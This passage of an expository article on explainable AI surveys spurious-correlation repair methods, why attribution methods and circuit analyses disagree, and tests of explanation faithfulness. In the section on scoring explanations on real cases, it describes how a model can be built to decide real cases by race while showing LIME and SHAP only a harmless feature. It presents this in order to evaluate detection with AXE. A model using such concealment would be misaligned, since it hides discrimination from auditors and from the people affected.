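Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses a generative model to change each image just enough to flip the classifier's answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed too. For a tagged X-ray of a sick patient, the generative model flips B's answer by erasing the tag. A radiologist would say that the patient is still sick, so CFKD then adds the altered X-ray to the training data with the label "disease". Many such images would fill the group of sick patients without tags, even if the original data had none, and nobody would have to name the cue or label which images contain it.

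### The results of the comparison

Delzer and Bender used five image datasets, each with a misleading cue. In Squares, a set of artificial pictures, the classifier judges the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background. Two datasets use photographs of celebrities. In one, the task is to recognise a smile, and the cue is the opacity of an added watermark. In the other, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples with and without breast cancer, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals. In Follicles, the classifier judges whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, and the cue is the follicle's size.

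For every dataset except Follicles, the researchers made two versions of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing between candidate models). In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has the cue and 98% of the other lacks it. This leaves two rare groups, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between images with and without the cue, so there is only one rare group. Follicles has 1,507 images and a milder, unintentional imbalance, with 7.8% of the images in its smallest group.

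Ordinary training failed badly on these data. On symmetric Squares, for example, the uncorrected classifier correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images but only 1.8% of the test images in its worst group. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images, in percent. The methods that need labels for the cue received correct ones. The last row is the average of the nine results above it.

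| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
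| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Average | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

A method based on explanations came first in seven of the nine cases. The averages suggest that this is due to CFKD and RR-ClArC, since P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy, Delzer and Bender's main measure, in six cases. But even the best method left accuracy for the worst group at around 50% to 70% in most of the harder cases, which would be unacceptable for a medical test.

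CFKD lowered performance on the worst-performing group in asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers could not find out why. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but only a pathologist can judge whether such an image is realistic and whether it shows cancer.

### Missing labels and tiny validation sets

All the methods except CFKD need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. The labels were good enough to use in only five of the nine cases. They were almost perfect for Squares, but SpRAy produced no usable labels for gender. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into the rare group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, and only 6 belonged there. The true group had 10 members, so precision was 0.2 and recall was 0.6.

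Even these labels took a lot of work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on plots. They already knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have done the same.

Some of SpRAy's failures may have revealed other correlations in the data. It grouped certain tissue images by a black bar and the blond-hair photographs by background colour. The bar appeared in only one class of that small sample, and the background was probably correlated with hair colour too. An auditor might want to know about both, but a correction method that received these groups as labels for the hospital or for gender would suppress the wrong feature.

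With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. On Follicles it fell from 66.7% to 45.8%, below that of the uncorrected classifier. But Group DRO's result on symmetric Smiling rose from 4.8% to 40.8% with the worse labels. Delzer and Bender attribute such changes mostly to the validation data.

With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A corrected model with a long-run accuracy of 40% on the group has a 16% chance of getting both images right, so if a developer tries 50 such models, about eight will look perfect. A much better model, with a long-run accuracy of 80%, has a 36% chance of missing at least one image and scoring below those eight. Methods with many settings, such as RR-ClArC, give a developer more chances to pick a model that scored well by luck. Choosing a layer for P-ClArC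 poses a similar problem. On asymmetric Blond, layer 1 scored highest on the validation images, though layer 6 did best on the test images.

Larger datasets reduce this noise but not the need for group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many correction methods, some of which train without group labels, but it selects the final version of each by worst-group accuracy, which requires them. CFKD avoids using group labels for selection by choosing the model whose counterfactuals the teacher most often accepts as real changes of class.

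### How fair was the comparison?

Several choices in the study favoured CFKD. A network trained on balanced data stood in for a human expert as CFKD's teacher, which gave CFKD information that the other methods didn't have. The teacher also judged four altered versions of every image. A human in that role would need to make about 4,000 judgements per dataset, whereas Group DRO needs 1,000 labels for the cue.

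The set-up also put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR's developers recommend retraining the last layer on images the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender had no unseen images left for this, so they used 32 training images, most of which the network already classified correctly, leaving DFR few errors to correct. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. The researchers made these choices so that every method would start with the same classifier and data, and they acknowledge that this probably held DFR back.

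The researchers also have ties to the methods that won. Bender led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote a 2025 paper on it. Christopher Anders, who led the work on P-ClArC, co-wrote the 2023 paper. The study is therefore not an independent test of CFKD, and Delzer and Bender know of no independent benchmark that includes either CFKD or RR-ClArC. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and the code is available for others to check.

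Other claims for explanation-based repair also come from the methods' developers. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an attribution method during training to find the regions whose removal would push the model towards a wrong answer. They mask those regions and also train the model on the masked pictures with the correct labels, so that a model that recognises swans by the head learns to use the neck and wings as well. They report that accuracy rose by 5.70% on ImageNet and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a variant that tests how well models cope with unfamiliar images. The main rival methods they name also use heatmaps, so beating those would not show that explanations are better than other kinds of repair.

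Masking may also leave a shortcut in place. If the developer of B masked the tags in sick patients' images, B would have to give the opacity more weight to classify those images correctly. But if the training data had no healthy patients with tags, nothing in training would penalize B for treating a tag as evidence of disease. The result could resemble model C, which flags any patient with an opacity or a tag.

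### When plain training does as well

Independent comparisons of older correction methods are less encouraging. Delzer and Bender cite five benchmark studies from 2021 to 2024 and say that the results are often mixed and that ordinary training sometimes matches or beats the best correction methods.

Some of those results may reflect the benchmarks more than the methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) examines eight benchmarks and 22 correction methods, and notes that published results often disagree. It argues that ordinary training should fail on a useful benchmark, that different methods should get clearly different scores on it, and that its results should agree with those of other valid benchmarks. One collection, ImageNetBG, doesn't produce a distinct worst group, and the methods all score about the same on it. If ordinary training does as well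 as a correction method there, it's probably because there was little to correct. The datasets Delzer and Bender made are at the opposite extreme, so a developer with a moderate imbalance and plenty of data can't expect gains as large as theirs.

A network that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the right features, as B has with its weight of 1 on the opacity. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used DFR to test whether methods such as Group DRO improve a network's features or only how it weighs them. According to *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), earlier research found that many of these methods work by learning a better final layer. If so, repairing a network can take little work for a developer who knows the cue and has enough examples without it. Developers often don't know the cue. The chest X-ray training images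 in the 2022 study had no group labels, so the researchers could not use Group DRO on them.

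## Why can one output have several explanations?

A developer who uses an explanation to repair a model needs it to identify the right cause, but there are often several explanations to choose from. They may differ because two methods measure different things about the same model, or because one method was run with different settings. Several accounts of a network's internal workings may also fit it equally well, or the explanations may describe different models that have the same score. An evaluator needs to know which of these has happened, because sometimes all the explanations are correct.

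### One answer, five measurements

Model C, which gives the tag and the opacity equal weight, flags every patient who has either. If 1 stands for "disease" and 0 for "no disease", its answer is the logical OR of the two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is the tag and $x_2$ the opacity. Take a patient with both, so that the answer is 1, and use a patient with neither as the baseline. There are at least five reasonable ways to measure what the tag contributed:

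| Question about the tag | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change without it? | $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$ | 0 |
| Would the output change if it faded very slightly? (gradient) | $1 - x_2$ | 0 |
| What does it add on average, over both orders of adding the features? (Shapley value) | $(1 + 0)/2$ | 1/2 |
| What does it add on the straight path from the baseline? (integrated gradients) | $\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha$ | 1/2 |
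| Would it be enough by itself? | $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$ | 1 |

The opacity gets the same five values, because the formula treats the two features alike.

All five calculations are right. Erasing the tag or the opacity alone changes nothing because the other is still there. Someone who took the two zeros to mean that neither feature matters could not explain why C flagged the patient. A counterfactual explanation avoids this mistake, since flipping the answer requires erasing both features, but it doesn't show that either feature alone would have been enough.

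The right measurement depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A doctor who wonders whether this patient's result depends on the tag needs the first measurement, and the 0 is reassuring. An evaluator worried that C will flag healthy patients at a hospital that tags everyone needs the last, and the 1 is a warning. The 1/2 doesn't directly answer either question.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreements like this to two sources. One is interaction between features, which for C is

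$$\Delta = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$$

So the two features together add 1 less than the sum of what they add separately. The tag's effect by itself, which the researchers call its pure effect, leaves out this interaction and is 1. The Shapley value includes half of the interaction, which gives 1/2. The full effect, measured with every other feature present, includes all of it, which gives 0. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if methods remove features in the same way, such differences are due entirely to interactions. Model B's score has no interactions, so LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients could all give the tag 3 and the opacity 1.

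The other source is correlation between features. This is why SHAP gave B's tag 2.4 with one kind of average and 1.7 with another.

Herbinger and colleagues propose dividing the data into regions where the methods agree. For C, two regions are enough, one for patients with an opacity and one for patients without. Among patients with an opacity, the tag never changes the answer, so every measurement gives 0 as long as the baseline patient also has an opacity. Among the others, the tag decides the answer and every measurement gives 1. These two statements describe C better than any single number. A model with many interacting features might need too many regions for a person to follow, so this approach has to accept some disagreement between the methods to keep the number of regions small.

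Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. Every attribution depends on choices, such as what counts as an absent feature and which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They therefore want researchers to state their choices, and they offer a ten-item checklist for this. The checklist would help a reader who knows which question needs answering, but it can't establish that a method measures what its developers claim, and a method can also fail to answer the question it was designed for.

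### What people do when methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements between them. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They worried instead when two methods picked different top features, ranked the features differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

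The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\big|T_k(E_a) \cap T_k(E_b)\big|}{k}$$

where $T_k(E)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest values in explanation $E$. Stricter measures also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last two compare the order of a chosen set of features.

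Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a collection of photographs. One table came from COMPAS, a system that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. On a neural network trained to predict those scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, but it could not fall below 0.6, because any two top-five lists drawn from only seven features must share at least three.

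Some of the disagreement had a pattern. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The plain gradient and integrated gradients, however, consistently disagreed. This is roughly what one would expect if the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature and the second pair measures how much the feature contributed. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

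On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP (1 would mean identical rankings) and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. These figures are not comparable, because LIME and SHAP ranked whole regions of a picture, presumably only a few, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels. A small shift in relevance between neighbouring pixels can change their ranks a great deal without making the heatmap look very different.

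Explanations can also disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers a model's score. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows four explanations of a network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. The patient's body mass index (BMI) counts against diabetes with SHAP but in favour of it with integrated gradients. One possible reason is that the methods used different reference points. A BMI that is below average but well above zero could lower the score compared with a typical patient and raise it compared with a baseline of zero.

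In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Of the reasons people gave, 33% were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Someone going by intuition would have favoured the wrong heatmap for model B.

Fourteen of the participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The researchers report that 86% of responses, from only 12 people, showed arbitrary rules or no solution.

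Another response is to train models so that explanation methods agree about them, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. A setting controls how much agreement to aim for. This could be useful if it makes a model simpler to describe. But the methods can agree and all be wrong, and the technique doesn't help evaluators judge a model that somebody else has already trained.

### One method, different settings

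An evaluator can get conflicting explanations from the same method by changing the comparison group. Suppose someone explains B's score for a patient with a tag and an opacity by comparing that patient with the average healthy patient. Only 2.5% of healthy patients have a tag and none has an opacity, so the tag contributes $3 \times 0.975$, or about 2.9, and the opacity contributes 1. If they use the average sick patient instead, the tag contributes only $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ and the opacity contributes nothing, because 90% of sick patients have a tag and all have an opacity. The first comparison explains why B's score is high enough to flag this patient, and the second explains why it is slightly higher than the average sick patient's score.

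Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied settings that have no such clear meaning. They used a form of occlusion to explain the output of a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images by classifying every pixel as water or background. They varied the size and shape of the patches and replaced them in five ways, such as with the lowest value in the image, a piece of another image, or the same pixels in random order.

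Different settings gave ambiguous and sometimes contradictory heatmaps, partly because the value used to replace a patch can mean something in a radar image. For example, calm water usually looks dark, so a patch filled with the lowest value may look like water to the network. The evaluator would then be measuring the effect of adding water instead of removing information. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite research in which the choice of patches and samples affected the heatmap more than the formula that turned the results into relevance did.

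Running LIME or the usual version of SHAP twice on the same input also gives slightly different numbers, because both use random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used repeated runs to measure this noise before testing whether grouping exact numbers, such as people's ages, into ranges affected the explanations. SHAP's value for age changed by more than its own noise in all six planned comparisons, but LIME's in only two. Without the repeated runs, a researcher could have mistaken LIME's noise for an effect of the grouping.

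An evaluator can reduce this kind of noise by taking more samples. More samples wouldn't help with the flood images or the choice between healthy and sick patients, because there each setting gives a different result no matter how precisely you measure it. A developer also can't certify a method as stable for all models. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites research on medical images in which the most repeatable method for one network design performed differently on another.

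### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside the network settles such disputes by giving a single explanation. They borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards of validity. Researchers who study circuits usually assume identifiability, for instance when they say they have discovered "the circuit" for a task.

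The researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They looked for explanations in two ways.

The first approach was to find circuits and then interpret them. The researchers deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and ran each remaining network on its own. If it still computed XOR without error, they called it a perfect circuit. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in the circuit so that the gates matched the neurons' activations at every step.

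The second was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR is the same as "A or B, and not both". If the network works this way, some neurons should carry the value of "A or B", and the researchers tested this by swapping activations between runs. They ran the network on a source input, such as (1, 0), for which "A or B" is 1. They then ran it on a base input, such as (0, 0), but gave the chosen neurons the activations from the source run. According to the algorithm, "A or B" is now 1 and "not both" is still 1, so the output should change from 0 to 1. The score is

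$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs of inputs for which network and algorithm agree after the swap}}{\text{all pairs of inputs}}$$

where IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy. A match between an algorithm's steps and groups of neurons is a perfect mapping if the score is 1 for every step.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a network that computes a function with four possible inputs. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, which makes more than 45,000 explanations that are valid by the usual standards. The researchers consider most of them incompatible with each other. When they searched for just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

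In one circuit from another XOR network, a neuron can be read as either of two logic gates, depending on which activations count as 1. It is a "not both" gate if activations above -0.003 count as 1, and a "neither" gate if only those above 0.321 do. Both readings work if the activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lowest when both are 1, and in between when they differ. A description with three levels would cover both readings, so some of the conflict probably comes from reducing graded activations to two values.

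Four of the 56 possible formulas for XOR also had perfect mappings in this network. The two simplest use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1 and which as 0, so they are barely different explanations. Other differences are more serious because they affect where the computation is said to happen. Two separate neurons could each serve as the "A or B" step, and an explanation could name either one.

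### Do larger networks have as many explanations?

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. The true counts are higher because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save computing time. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

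By contrast, the number of explanations fell significantly when a network with three neurons per hidden layer had to learn more logic gates at once, up to four. It did not clearly change from four to six. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more tasks to learn has less spare capacity.

Training on noisy inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. The researchers also found several explanations for untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance, so training is not the only cause of the problem.

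To test a more realistic task, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, so they searched only its last layers, which they had made very narrow. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network, and designers would not normally make the last layers so narrow. The result shows that the problem can occur in a network trained on real images, but not how common it is.

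Nobody can count every possible explanation for a large language model. It has far more parts that could form circuits, which should increase the number, but it also learns a huge range of tasks, which might reduce it. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to larger models, and say that anyone who believes the problem disappears there should show why. The exact counts surely don't carry over, but some redundancy does. Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research on what it calls the hydra effect, in which disabling one part of a model doesn't change its behaviour because other parts compensate.

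### Too little evidence or too many causes?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same output. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between them. The other is overdetermination, where the system contains several causes, each sufficient to produce the output.

Suppose an evaluator of the X-ray models has only X-rays that show both a tag and an opacity or neither. Model B and model C give the same answers on all of them, and so would a model that used only the opacity. The case is underspecified because the evaluator can't tell which kind of model produced the answers. A positive answer on a single X-ray with an opacity and no tag would rule out B, which would call it negative. But even if the evaluator knows C's formula exactly, "because of the tag" and "because of the opacity" are both correct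 explanations for a patient with both features. More evidence can't reduce them to one, because each feature is sufficient for C's answer.

The same paper shows what this means for circuits with a very small example. A network has one input, which two internal units, A and B, both copy. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. The table shows what the network does and what each possible circuit predicts:

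| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual test of a circuit covers only the first two columns, and three circuits pass it. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats them alike can break the tie, since they play identical roles. If the evaluator also sets each unit to 1 by hand, only the circuit with both units predicts every result.

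The two problems therefore need different remedies. For underspecification, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends narrowing the set of admissible explanations, for example by preferring simple ones. New inputs that separate the candidates also help when available, such as the X-ray with an opacity and no tag. For overdetermination, the paper recommends more varied interventions. Preferring simple explanations can do harm here because it discards a real cause. An engineer who accepted the circuit with only A and then disabled A would see no change in the network's behavior.

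The right interventions were easy to find with two units, but in a large network a backup route may operate only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose it. The interchange test that Méloux and colleagues used already applies a fairly rich set of interventions, yet 159 mappings remained. Their counts probably include both problems. A neuron that fits two logic gates looks like underspecification, while two neurons that can both serve as "A or B" may be real duplicates.

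### Different models with the same score

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, and each may rely on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Models A and B, which have identical precision and recall, are one example, and the networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds are another.

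An explanation that says A relies on the lungs and one that says B relies on the tag can both be completely faithful. The Rashomon effect makes it harder to choose a model, but not to explain a given one. It also means that an explanation may stop being true when a developer retrains the model, even with the same data and an equally good score. For the same reason, the neural networks in the 1990s pneumonia project may not have learned the readable model's rule about asthma, though rejecting them was a sensible precaution.

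Models can differ in this way even if they always give the same answers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses one explanation method, SHAP, to compare models that make the same predictions. It finds that their attributions still differ and traces this to the model class, the general kind of formula that training adjusts. Correlated features make such differences possible. If the tag and the opacity always occurred together, a model with weights of 3 and 1 on them would produce the same scores as one with weights of 1 and 3.

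Models with similar scores often give different answers. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Models with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions, and the best models on 16% to 38%. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly can disagree on anywhere from none to 40% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

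These disagreements can change the results of research. Yang and Wang reanalysed published studies in education and political science, using language models to label the data. Switching between models with similar scores changed some estimated effects by more than 80% and sometimes reversed their direction. The study compares the models' answers, not their explanations, so it doesn't show that the models reason differently.

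### When several explanations can all be true

Explanations of the same output can look different and all be true. "B answers 'disease' because of the tag" describes B's behaviour. "These units respond to metal and raise the score" describes its mechanism, and "most of the sick patients in the training data had tags" describes how it came to work that way. An engineer, a radiologist and a hospital manager might each need a different explanation.

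Philosophers of science call this view explanatory pluralism. It holds that the world is too complex for any single explanation to cover, so explanations with different purposes or levels of detail can coexist. Méloux and colleagues accept this and tried to exclude such cases from their counts. They call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

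Their definition may still be too broad. If a network has two copies of the value of "A or B", two explanations that place it in different neurons are both true. They conflict only if each is presented as the whole mechanism. Describing a circuit as one sufficient route to the output would remove some of the conflict, but explanations that assign different algorithms to the same neurons would still conflict.

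A pragmatic pluralist would go further and accept even incompatible explanations if they help people predict and control a model. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. On this view, it doesn't matter that the XOR network has tens of thousands of valid explanations, provided that people can use the chosen one to answer their questions correctly. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm can't accept this, but still needs evidence to show which algorithm it is.

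According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers may choose what to explain, which kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure errors. Once they have made these choices, how well an explanation fits is a matter of fact. If several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting the whole set instead of picking one.

The remaining ambiguity matters more for some decisions than for others. If every circuit that fits a network includes units that respond to hospital tags, an evaluator doesn't need to know which circuit is right to report that the network uses the tags. A developer who wants to remove the tags' influence needs to know more, because if ten circuits can each carry the signal from the tag to the answer, disabling one still leaves nine that can carry it.

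## How can one tell whether an explanation reflects what the model does?

Several explanations of one output can all be true, but an explanation can also be false. We can tell from B's formula that a heatmap of the lungs would misrepresent B. Researchers can't check real networks this way, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They change the model, the input or an internal activation and check whether the result fits the explanation, or they try to predict the model's answers from the explanation.

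### Scrambling the model

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when somebody replaces the learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising image classifiers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Heatmaps made with the plain gradient changed, but those made with Guided Backprop hardly did. As Nauta and colleagues note, the study also showed that heatmaps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which does not use the classifier. These outlines look convincing because they trace the object that people expect the model to use.

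Suppose B's weights change from 3 and 1 to -2 and 0.5. For a patient with both features, the integrated gradients also change from 3 and 1 to -2 and 0.5, so this method passes. An edge detector fails because it would draw the same tag and lungs as before.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because new weights would give new speckle. A failure can also be misleading. Integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black, so the heatmap of a white digit on a black background still looks like the digit after randomisation, even if the scores of all the digit's pixels have changed.

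### Deleting and inserting features

Another test removes the features in the order in which the explanation ranks them and records the model's score after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ top-ranked features, out of $n$, the result is

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A low value is good, because removing the most important features first should make the score fall quickly. Insertion works the other way round. It starts from a blank input and adds the top-ranked features first, so a high value is good. For a patient with a tag and an opacity, B's scores are:

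| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, then opacity | 2.5, -0.5, -1.5 | 0.17 | -1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Opacity, then tag | 2.5, 1.5, -1.5 | 0.83 | -1.5, -0.5, 2.5 | 0.17 |

The correct ranking does better on both tests, but the tests can also give conflicting results. Model C flags a patient who has either feature. If we add a third patch that doesn't affect C's answer, such as a rib, the ranking "tag, rib, opacity" gets the best possible result on insertion (0, 1, 1, 1, with C's answers coded as 1 and 0) and the worst possible on deletion (1, 1, 1, 0). A ranking does well on insertion if its first patches are enough to produce the answer, but to do well on deletion it must begin with all the patches that have to be removed before the answer changes.

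Both tests also give the model unfamiliar images, and the unfamiliarity alone can lower its score. Some researchers therefore retrain the model on the altered images before measuring its performance, but then they are testing a different model. If they erased all the tags and retrained B, it would learn to use the opacity, which matches the diagnosis in all 1,000 X-rays. Its accuracy would rise from 96% to 100%, wrongly suggesting that the original model did not rely on the tag.

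### Rankings that depend on the metric

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the choice of test matters. Its benchmark, LATEC, ranks 17 explanation methods by 20 metrics, 11 of which are meant to measure faithfulness. It covers images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's surface).

The faithfulness metrics often disagreed. On images, a version of relevance propagation that uses a network's attention patterns ranked first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first on one metric and 11th or lower on the other ten. A developer could make either method look excellent or poor by choosing which metric to report. For four methods, including occlusion, the metrics for a given property agreed significantly better than random rankings in only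 about 27% of cases.

Rankings of the explanation methods mostly carried over between datasets and network designs, as long as the type of data stayed the same. Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and for stability under small changes. But rankings could differ greatly between types of data. LIME, for example, had the worst average rank for faithfulness on images and the best on point clouds.

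Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting how much the metrics disagree as well as the average rank. This protects against a lucky choice of metric, but not against errors that the metrics share, which they may have because many of them alter the input. The benchmark also only compares the 17 methods with each other, so one of them would come first even if none were faithful. The researchers say they did not test whether any single method is faithful in general.

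### Scoring explanations on real cases only

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that someone can alter an input so that its heatmap changes arbitrarily while the model's prediction stays the same. A dishonest developer can also build a model that misleads the explanation method. LIME and SHAP, for example, run the model on artificial copies of a case, so the developer can make a model that decides real cases by race and artificial ones by some harmless feature. The explanations then show only the harmless feature.

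Rawal and colleagues argue that tests based on altered inputs have the same weakness as the explanation methods they are meant to check. If a test measures how well a weighted sum predicts the model's output on artificial copies, the winning explanation is whichever one minimises that error, and LIME finds its explanations in just this way. Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases:

1. Take the $n$ features that an explanation ranks highest for a case, ignoring whether they count for or against the answer.
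2. Find the $k$ other cases that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's answer for the original case from its answers for those neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every case and report the share of correct predictions.

The researchers tested AXE on models built to deceive, using three datasets about credit and crime. In each of ten comparisons, they checked whether a metric scored explanations that named the protected feature (race or gender) above those that named a harmless decoy. AXE did so every time, with scores of at least 0.95 for the protected feature and at most 0.77 for the decoys. A metric that alters the features identified as important failed in three comparisons, and one that alters the features identified as unimportant failed in seven.

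These results show that AXE can detect this kind of deception, but it measures how well a feature predicts the model's answers, not whether the model uses the feature. For model B, with enough neighbours, an explanation that always names the tag scores 1.00. One that always names the opacity scores 0.96, because B's answer matches the opacity in 960 of the 1,000 images. If the tag and the opacity always occurred together, both explanations would score 1.00. AXE avoids artificial inputs, so it could not separate the two features by testing the model on images with only one of them. Similarly, at a hospital without tags, AXE could not reveal that model C would flag anyone who wore one.

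AXE also cannot resolve disagreements about the direction of an effect, because it ignores direction. For the diabetes patient whose body mass index counted against the diagnosis with SHAP and in favour of it with integrated gradients, the SHAP explanation scored 1.0 and the integrated gradients explanation scored 0.8. The higher score does not show that SHAP had the direction right.

### Planting the right answer

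Researchers can build a model with a known flaw and check whether explanations reveal it, as in the experiments with planted hospital tags. This is the clearest test available if someone first confirms that the model uses the planted signal. However, planted flaws may not be typical of natural ones.

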